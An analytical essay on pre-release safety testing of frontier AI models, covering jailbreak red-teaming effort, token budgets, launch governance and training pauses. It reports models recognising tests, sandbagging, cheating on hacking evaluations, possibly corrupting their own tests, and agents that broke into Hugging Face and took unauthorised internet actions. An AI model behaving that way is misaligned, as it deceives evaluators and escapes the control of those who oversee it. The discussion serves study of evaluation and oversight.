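A developer's own testing is usually much larger than any outside evaluator's. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip, measured here in equivalent hours on an older Nvidia chip, the A100.) For GPT-6 Astra, it reported 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated red-teaming. That figure leaves out other parts of the work and the computing used by the attacking models, so the lower number does not mean OpenAI tested Astra less.

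These totals also don't measure how long the testing lasted. A thousand such chips would take 29 days to deliver 700,000 GPU-hours, while ten thousand would take less than three. A company could spend more on testing each year and still give its staff less time to study the results. System cards rarely include the dates needed to check this.

Hurry can also affect safeguards in ways that the length of a testing window doesn't reveal. In its card for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had focused on making its new classifiers robust and broad "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and would make them more precise later. This is a rare public admission that a wish for speed shaped a safety measure, although Anthropic chose to err on the side of caution and did not mention a rival.

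### Large models and small updates

A short test is less worrying when a model differs little from one that evaluators already know. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT with revised versions, which it described in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). Counting that update as a flagship would put the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, 28 days later, whereas the first table puts Astra about 135 days after GPT-5.5. OpenAI covered GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix to Astra's card because it had trained them in much the same way as Astra.

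Evaluators do not always get more time to test models that are bigger advances. METR had two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model within an existing generation, but OpenAI gave Apollo Research three days to test Astra, the first model of the GPT-6 generation. Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Apollo was studying deception, not hacking, and other evaluators also tested Astra, though OpenAI did not publish how long they had.

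It can be hard to judge from launches alone how much a new model improves on the last, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. Because the model's abilities had grown so much, Anthropic decided against general release and gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work, so it does not appear among the flagships. When Anthropic later released Fable 5 to the public, its underlying model was only modestly stronger than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests, so evaluators had already seen much of what was new.

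METR ran the model behind Fable 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, compared the results with those of an early Mythos Preview checkpoint, and used what it knew about the general trend. It called the result "preliminary" and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations, and more information from Anthropic.

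## Whether shorter testing finds less

A three-day testing window matters only if a longer one would have found more. Critics think it would have, and think companies have skimped on testing to launch sooner. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who said companies should now be "more cautious, not less". OpenAI replies that better methods allow the same testing in less time. Both could be right. If automation halves the time a set of tests takes, a company can spend the saved days on harder tests or launch earlier, and a rival's launch makes launching earlier more tempting.

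### The case for faster testing

In April 2025, days after the Financial Times reported on the short tests of o3, OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. The company argued for automated evaluations that could keep up with a "faster cadence", because new reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run. The next day it launched o3, its first release under the updated framework.

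The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires every covered model to go through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with warning scores that OpenAI sets in advance. "Deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, check that the automated tests measure the right things. But if a model stays below the warning scores, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can skip the deep dive and conclude that the model has not reached a dangerous level. OpenAI also expects most launches to reuse existing safeguards and need little new stress-testing.

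Testing can take less time without being less thorough. A team that built its test software for the last model can start testing the next one immediately, and a team that tests during training has less to do at the end. UK AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the result is precise or stable enough, which saves computing power with almost no loss. The Decoder reported that Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

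A warning score is useful only if the automated test can detect the danger. If OpenAI checks its automated tests with a deep dive on one model and then relies on them for the next three, it assumes the tests work equally well on all four. OpenAI partly accounts for this risk by treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Another argument for shorter tests is that each new model differs less from the last. Charnock and colleagues accept that limited outside access might be enough for a minor update. But it is hard to judge how much a model has changed before testing it, even between checkpoints of the same model. After testing Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated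 networks for a model to attack. It completed the previously unsolved range in three of ten attempts. An evaluator who had seen only the earlier checkpoint would have underestimated the model.

Efficiency also can't explain why a company stops doing some tests. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, was glad overall about the update but objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The framework suggests testing fine-tuned versions of a model if OpenAI plans to let the public download it. OpenAI also stopped testing before release for persuasion, the risk its staff had disagreed about after the GPT-4o launch. Haste may not be the reason, since a safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

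### What extra effort finds

Staff time clearly improved results in at least one case. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the tools, instructions and other scaffolding around a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An evaluator with only one week to test a new model could not have done this work.

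The same experiment also supports OpenAI's argument. The institute's best scaffold reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the computing budget that a basic one needed. Once testers have built good scaffolding, they can reuse it and get more from a short testing period. But a hurried test that uses only basic scaffolding could make a stronger new model look weaker than its predecessor. On a well-known set of programming tasks, the newest models with basic scaffolding historically scored below the previous generation with the best scaffolding available, although the gap has narrowed.

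Testers can also let the model work for longer, which they measure in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens and let them submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose substantially in hacking, mathematics and some other fields, and newer models usually scored higher than older ones with large token budgets. The table adds results from UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Its "task length" is the time a human expert would need for hacking tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time.

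| What the institute measured | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Task length for one recent model | About 40 minutes, with 2.5 million tokens | About 4 hours, with 50 million |
| Task length for the most capable models | About 2 hours, with 2.5 million tokens | About 14 hours, with 50 million |
| A 32-step simulated attack on a company network | No model finished with under 30 million tokens | Some models finished |
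| Medical questions | Scores levelled off within the usual budget | Little further gain |

A low score on a small token budget may therefore mean only that the model ran out of tokens. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, enough to change a decision about its risk. The evidence is strongest for hacking, where a model can check whether an attack has worked. UK AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not extend to all software tasks. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) suggests that a score alone is enough if a larger budget barely changes it, but not if the score is still rising as the budget grows.

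Using more tokens does not always take more days, because testers can run many attempts at once. Tokens are not very expensive either. At a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost UK AISI about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Limits on access can matter more. If each attempt takes six hours and the evaluator can run 20 at a time, the 355 attempts take four and a half days. If the evaluator shares that capacity equally with four other groups, the same attempts take 22 days. A developer could make up for a short testing window by letting evaluators run more attempts at once.

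METR has said more about how its short testing windows limit its conclusions than about what work was left undone because of them. Its remarks about o3 and Fable 5 are evidence that it was less certain than it wanted to be, but not that it missed a dangerous ability. The GPT-4 tester's account of abilities found late is more direct evidence, but it is too vague to establish whether shorter testing finds less.

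### Why a fixed window covers less

Better safeguards take longer to test. UK AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for harmful biology requests in two models released six months apart. Getting past the earlier model's safeguards took them ten minutes with an attack that was already public. For the later model, they had to invent a new attack, which took more than seven hours.

Suppose one expert has three eight-hour days to find a jailbreak, and each hour of work has the same chance of success. If finding one takes seven hours on average, the expert has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding. If safeguards improve by another factor of 40, the average rises to 280 hours and the chance falls to 8 per cent. If the same three-day test then finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the safeguards are secure.

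A jailbreak that is harder for testers to find is also harder for attackers to find, so missing it is less serious. But attackers collectively have much more time than testers. If 1,000 people as skilled as UK AISI's experts each spent an hour on the stronger model, together they would find an average of three or four jailbreaks. Most attackers are less skilled than that, though they can copy a method once someone publishes it.

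Safeguards have not improved this much everywhere. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the institute, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but ten minutes on other harmful subjects. A short test would still expose the weaker areas. Davies also calls the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric", because attackers get better too. UK AISI has introduced an automated way to find universal jailbreaks, which could save experts a lot of time.

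Testers need to check fixes as well as find jailbreaks. UK AISI took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version held up, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. With more time before the launch, OpenAI might have fixed the problem and let the institute test again.

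Longer tasks have a similar effect. In UK AISI's results, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, and the tokens needed for each task grow 3.5 to 5.9 times. If the evaluator's capacity stays the same, a set of tests that takes five days with this year's longest tasks would take 17 to 29 days with next year's. A tester who keeps to five days has to drop tasks or stop the model early, and stopping early affects the longest tasks most.

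Faster models and more parallel attempts could offset this growth, and newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens. A company that uses these improvements to justify a fixed testing window should be able to show that its testers still finish their longest tasks.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Reusable tests also stop being useful once models advance beyond them. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, according to a passage of the system card that miclchen quotes. This is unusually direct evidence that time limited what an evaluator could conclude. Apollo needed time to develop new tests, so repeating existing ones for another week would not have solved the problem. It is unclear from the passage whether Anthropic had brought the launch forward or would have waited if Apollo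 had asked.

Some of Anthropic's tests had also become too easy for its models. Opus 4.6 solved about 100 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when given 30 attempts at each. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of the system card, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". A test that nearly every new model passes is quick to run, but it can't measure how much more dangerous the latest model is.

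Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's models were improving faster than the company could maintain its formal tests, and that the company had gone ahead on the basis of "vibes". If a model passes every test for an ability, Mowshowitz wrote, a company should either presume the model has the ability or find better tests. The first option takes no extra time, and it is safe if the company then applies the safeguards the ability requires.

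Building a better test can be slow and expensive. A customer asked EquiStamp, an outside evaluation company, for a harder version of a hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, its chief executive, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A test with ten could therefore cost up to $1 million before anyone ran it. An evaluator cannot build such a test within a few days of receiving a model, but it could start months earlier if a developer or government paid for the work.

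Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the tests used to evaluate it. This can save engineers days of work, but the model could introduce a mistake, by accident or not, that hides one of its faults. Engineers could catch some of these mistakes by running the repaired test on an older model with known results. Mowshowitz complained more broadly that most of the system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. If he is right, Anthropic saved time partly by giving up independent checks.

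### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves well because it recognises a test can mislead testers even when they have plenty of time. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 could often tell evaluations from real use, even when it did not say so. Mowshowitz quotes that finding in the second part of *Claude Opus 4.6* and agrees with the company that this was not yet distorting the results much.

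Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, 10,000 test conversations will reveal one fault on average instead of ten. Testers can make up for this by running ten times as many. If it recognises every test, even a million test conversations will reveal nothing. In that case, extra days help only if testers use them to make the tests more like real use, or to find evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour in a test.

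Models may also deliberately underperform in tests. In its trends report, UK AISI found that models could do this when told to, but it had not yet detected one doing so on its own. Its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. To account for this risk, OpenAI's framework calls for better elicitation or a cautious estimate of the model's true ability.

Cheating is a different problem because it can make a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Software may produce a score within hours, but someone still has to check how the model got it. The institute has built a tool to help evaluators follow an agent's work, so automation can speed up part of that checking too.

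### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The number of faults found per tester-day can be a misleading measure of efficiency because testers usually find the easy faults first. Suppose a team finds eight serious faults in its first five days and four more in the next ten. If the company cuts the test to five days, the rate doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 faults a day, even though the team misses a third of the faults it would have found in the longer test. A fair comparison would cover the first five days of both the old and new processes, as well as the total faults each finds.

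Even the total number of faults found can fall for a good reason, because a safer model has fewer to find. Companies could account for this by planting known faults in a test version of a model. A team might find 16 of 20 planted faults under the old three-week process. If it then finds 16 of 20 equally difficult faults under a new one-week process, it has become more efficient, but if it finds only eight, it has lost coverage. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the result would apply mainly to faults of the same kind.

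A more direct experiment would give two equally skilled teams the same checkpoint, one for five days and the other for 20. The teams would not share results, and someone who didn't know which team found a fault would judge how serious it was. If the longer test rarely found anything that would have changed the launch decision, the shorter one would be good enough for similar models. The experiment would need several models, because one serious late discovery could be luck.

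If the score on an automated test was still rising when the test stopped, a longer test might have found more. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra computing power no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. A developer could show which of its short tests were long enough by publishing how scores changed with computing power. It could also publish how many planned attempts its testers dropped or stopped early.

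A company could use faults that appear after release to learn what shorter testing missed. It could run its existing tests on the released version to see whether they catch each fault. If a test does, the company could check whether staff had skipped that test before launch, run it only on an earlier checkpoint, or seen the result and launched anyway. Skipped tests would support the claim that the company cut corners, whereas a fault that no existing test catches would point to a gap in the methods. The company would need to do the same for launches with longer testing, because a few skipped tests would prove little if they were just as common in those launches.

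## Who can stop a launch

Longer testing can prevent harm only if someone who sees the results can delay the launch. At the leading AI companies, that power usually belongs to executives who are also responsible for getting products out on time. Safety staff advise them, and a board can sometimes overrule them. None of the five companies compared below has set a minimum number of days for testing in its safety framework.

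### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, staff run automated evaluations and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If a model reaches the "High" level for a danger such as help with biological weapons, they also write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews these reports and can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

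OpenAI's advisory group has little protection from pressure to meet a launch date. Company leaders appoint its chair and members, who serve for one year and need the leaders' approval to stay longer. Leaders can also decide without the group, which under the framework does not have the ability to "filibuster". Because launches don't need the group's approval, the chief executive could still launch a model in two days as planned, even if the group wanted five more days to test it.

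One defence of this arrangement is that a single person answers for each decision, and a committee that loses nothing from delays can't hold up a product indefinitely. But OpenAI could also prevent endless reviews by giving the group a deadline, without letting leaders launch before the review ends.

The framework also limits the group's remit to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, so it did not require the group to review that month's GPT-4o update, which flattered users.

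Outsiders know little about the people involved. In April 2025, Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked on ChatGPT's launch, chaired the advisory group. It also reported that OpenAI's framework did not name the group's members. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the board's committee, which Sam Altman had left the year before. A former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were so "siloed" that the employee could never tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

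It is also hard to tell who runs the tests. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had spread its preparedness work across several teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Eight days after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". The framework it published the following April did not guarantee any additional testing time.

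OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, makes a firmer commitment that OpenAI will not deploy a model with more than an acceptable level of remaining risk until further safeguards reduce that risk. The threshold for severe harm is also much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI has to document why it considers the risk acceptable, and the board of its Irish subsidiary provides oversight for European purposes. But OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, and it refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who approves a launch.

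OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out. This practice could limit the damage from short tests, because an inconclusive test then leads to stronger safeguards, if the company has them ready.

GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating triggered the strictest rule in the 2025 framework, which requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that Astra was nearing that level for cybersecurity and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached it and set out the safeguards required. OpenAI announced the launch two days later. The company had anticipated the rating for at least two weeks and had paused some training, so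 it may not have rushed the safeguards. However, it set the standard, judged whether Astra met it and chose the launch date.

### Reviews before staff use and before release

OpenAI added checks earlier in development after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

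Before staff can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. It also replays records from Codex, its coding tool, to see how the model tends to act in real work. Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and attacks the safeguards with automated tools. Outside testers examine the most capable models, and OpenAI reviews the alerts its monitoring raised while staff used the model.

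The first review is the easiest to enforce because it usually comes before the company has promised customers anything. A fault found then delays an internal tool, while one found a week before launch delays a product that customers and investors are expecting. Staff then use the model in their real work, which gives OpenAI evidence that a laboratory test may miss. Internal use also creates new dangers, since the model can now reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

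These reviews could still become a formality. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, but 日本時事新聞 does not describe the group's involvement as automatic. A company in a hurry could also cut the period of staff use to a few days unless a rule prevented it.

OpenAI also wants to introduce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about whether a system's risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. A safety case requires the developer to show that a launch is safe, so an unfinished test counts against launching, whereas in an ordinary review a launch may go ahead if testers have found no reason to stop it.

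OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and did not claim that it could already meet that standard. It said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

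### Decisions at four other companies

Other companies' rules are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most of the frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

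The table compares OpenAI's arrangement with the frameworks that the other four companies had in 2025.

| Company | Who runs the tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Minimum testing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own staff, plus outsiders for some models | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person they name | The board | None |
| Anthropic | Mostly its own staff | Its own staff, with comments from other experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, which hears of the decision before deployment | None |
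| Google DeepMind | Its own staff, plus some outsiders | Not specified | Internal governance councils | Not specified | None |
| Meta | Its own staff, plus some outsiders | A mixed team of reviewers | An unnamed "leadership team" | Not specified | None |
| xAI | Mostly its own staff | Not specified | Not specified, though "risk owners" handle particular risks | Not specified | None |

Anthropic is the only one of the 12 companies that documented an executive risk officer in detail, according to Stelling and colleagues. The officer decides jointly with the chief executive, a stronger role than advising. But Jared Kaplan, who held the position in 2025, was a co-founder with a large personal interest in the company's success. An officer from outside might find it easier to insist on a delay but harder to judge the technical evidence.

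Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on using internal auditors, who could check whether staff had completed the tests their company's framework required. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop such practices. The assessment also rates what companies wrote, so a company with a vague framework may score poorly but still test carefully.

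### Clauses about rivals

Some frameworks let a company lower its safeguards because of what a competitor does. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and may then adjust its own requirements only if it

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
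- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's unsafe release raises the risk to everyone and limits how much harm OpenAI can prevent by being cautious. If attackers can already get dangerous help elsewhere, blocking them on ChatGPT prevents fewer attacks.

Critics saw the clause as an admission. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said it showed that "competitive pressure—not safety" governed the company's decisions, Goldman and Kahn reported. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

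The conditions make the clause narrower than those reactions suggest. It concerns safeguards, not the length of testing, and a rival's earlier launch date does not trigger it. A hurried company might also not have time to confirm how well a rival protects its model. If OpenAI kept to the conditions, it would have to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders could object.

Even so, a series of small increases in risk could add up. Suppose one company's weak safeguards lead to 100 successful attacks a year. A second company estimates that relaxing its own safeguards would add only three, because most attackers already use the first company's model. It might reasonably call that increase small, and a third and fourth company might judge their own increases the same way. All of these companies could end up with weaker safeguards than before, even if each remained slightly more protective than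 the first.

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group should also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. This is part of the ordinary review, and OpenAI does not have to announce it publicly.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already had a similar clause. If another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the American government to regulate. The February 2026 revision went much further. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not implement the required safeguards. Time magazine reported that the new version instead commits the company to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It also promises to delay development if Anthropic's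 leaders think both that the company leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Kaplan told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on risk, which could make its decisions easier to criticise.

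Chris Painter, policy director at the evaluator METR, told the magazine that the change suggested methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He also worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. A fixed commitment to pause would have created such a moment.

The new condition resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is large. The condition is weak in a close race, where it may be unclear who is ahead. If each of three companies believes that a rival leads, a promise of this kind would not require any of them to delay. A company can also lead in coding and trail in biology, which makes it easy for its executives to decide that it is not the leader.

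Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. Meta's framework used the test of whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could make Meta's own look acceptable. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry over time.

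### The Deployment Safety Board

Before most of these frameworks existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. Disputes about the board show how a company can bypass a review without anyone formally overruling it.

The first dispute concerned a test of GPT-4 in India in late 2022, months before the model's public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had put the model into a version of Bing there without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had. The confirmation makes it more likely that the Indian user who complained about "Sydney" in November 2022 had used an early version of the chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023.

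OpenAI's directors learned of the test from an employee, according to a Wall Street Journal account by Keach Hagey, a biographer of Altman. After a long board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned the breach, the employee stopped a director in the hallway and asked about it. The safety board could not have stopped the test if nobody asked for its approval, and the directors could not respond to the breach until they heard about it.

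Hagey also describes a meeting that winter in which Altman said the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one.

The third dispute was over whether a model needed review. In 2023, Hagey reports, Altman said that OpenAI's legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4, did not have to go before the safety board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who said he was confused about where Altman had got that idea. This does not prove that Altman meant to avoid the review, since he could have misunderstood a conversation. But a model classed as a minor update could have reached customers without a review.

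The 2025 framework partly addresses this problem by letting the Safety Advisory Group settle doubtful cases. It also covers minor updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability. But staff may not discover such an increase without testing the update, so a decision to skip the tests can depend on a guess about their results.

Toner said on The TED AI Show in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI. She said this made it basically impossible for them to know how well those processes worked, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The same month, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, wrote in The Economist that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

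Both directors had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, so they had reason to defend that decision. OpenAI replied that WilmerHale, an outside law firm, had found the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That finding concerns why the directors acted and does not show that they had received accurate information about safety reviews.

Altman returned within five days, after nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. The board had full legal authority over him but could not make its decision last. A board might find it easier to delay a product for two weeks, which is a much smaller step. But directors who expect staff and investors to side with the chief executive may hesitate to do even that.

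### What could withstand a launch date

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group usually knows about a model early and understands the tests, but its members depend on the leaders they advise. The board's committee is more independent and, on paper, has the strongest power to delay a launch at OpenAI. The company announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Safety remained under the nonprofit's control after the company's 2025 restructuring.

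The committee's ability to stop a launch in time depends on what information it gets and when. If tests end on Wednesday, the advisory group meets on Thursday and the chief executive approves a Monday launch on Friday, the committee has one weekend to read the evidence and reverse an announced decision. It would have a better chance if it received the test plan at the start and heard directly from testers who wanted more time.

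Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit is providing less oversight than intended and may lack the staff and access to provide more. The group acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public, so the committee may be more active than it appears.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model that reaches a critical level of ability can go on general release only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate, so an unfinished review should delay the launch. But the body's members work for the company, as did those of the Google review council that was told to "get in line" after ChatGPT's success.

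At Anthropic, an independent trust can appoint a majority of the board, which gives safety-minded directors a secure position. The trust and the board learn of a deployment decision before it takes effect, but only after the chief executive and the risk officer have made it. Meta's and xAI's frameworks contain too little detail to judge whether anyone there could refuse a planned launch date.

OpenAI's new review before staff use may therefore do more in practice than a board's power to cancel a launch, because any delay would come when delaying is still easy. The review would be stronger if leaders could not waive it and testers had a guaranteed number of days. Some people in the industry also want outsiders to have a say. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favours mandatory frameworks that auditors and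 governments enforce. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the company's pilot scheme for outside researchers was much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

Companies could show that their internal reviews have power over launches by publishing how many launches each review delayed, for how long, and how often leaders went ahead against reviewers' advice. If a review never delayed a launch, the reviewers may have found nothing wrong, but the figures would at least show whether leaders had ever accepted a delay that reviewers recommended.

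## When companies delayed or paused instead

Companies do not publish how often safety reviews delay launches, but they have announced some delays. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back models or stopped training while rivals were close behind. Competitive pressure therefore doesn't always prevent a delay, although only some of these delays gave testers more time with a model before its release.

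### OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025

OpenAI originally planned to release gpt-oss, its downloadable model, in early summer 2025. In June, Sam Altman moved the launch to later in the summer, saying the research team had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. On 11 July, days before the new date, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He did not say how long this would take. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late.

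The stated reason is plausible, because OpenAI cannot recall a downloaded model and so had more to gain from finding faults before the launch. The fine-tuning tests it ran on gpt-oss also take time. The delay probably cost little money, because OpenAI earns nothing directly from downloads. It may have reduced the attention gpt-oss received, since the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open model, Kimi K2, on the day Altman announced the delay. A sceptic could say that OpenAI wanted to avoid an unflattering comparison with Kimi K2.

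### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Most of the pauses in 2026 came after models in training or testing took unauthorised actions on the internet, in some cases against other organisations' systems.

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tried smaller runs. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety.

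OpenAI gave two reasons for pausing: the July incident and early evidence that Astra might be "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating at which its own framework required a halt. The dates suggest that the incident mattered more for the two-week pause. The pause began in late July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), but OpenAI did not conclude until early August that it could not rule out the rating.

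That conclusion led to further delays. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also promised more tests of the model's safeguards, and outside testing by government agencies and safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slower release. Astra launched 27 days after the announcement, but OpenAI had not previously given a launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how many days these measures added.

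The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered OpenAI's most capable models. "All inference for our most capable models remains stopped," Micah Carroll, who leads some of its preparedness work, wrote during the pause, using the term for running a trained model. The pause followed the first incident OpenAI had reported since it tightened its controls in August, so those controls had been insufficient. OpenAI said it would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that training and internal use restarted under tighter security.

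OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If 10,000 chips run models under this monitoring, OpenAI needs about 2,000 more to monitor them.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol during the second pause, so customers would hardly have noticed it. A company can stop training its strongest models and still match its rivals' launches, at least for a few weeks, by releasing models it has already trained.

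### Anthropic's pauses and its November announcement

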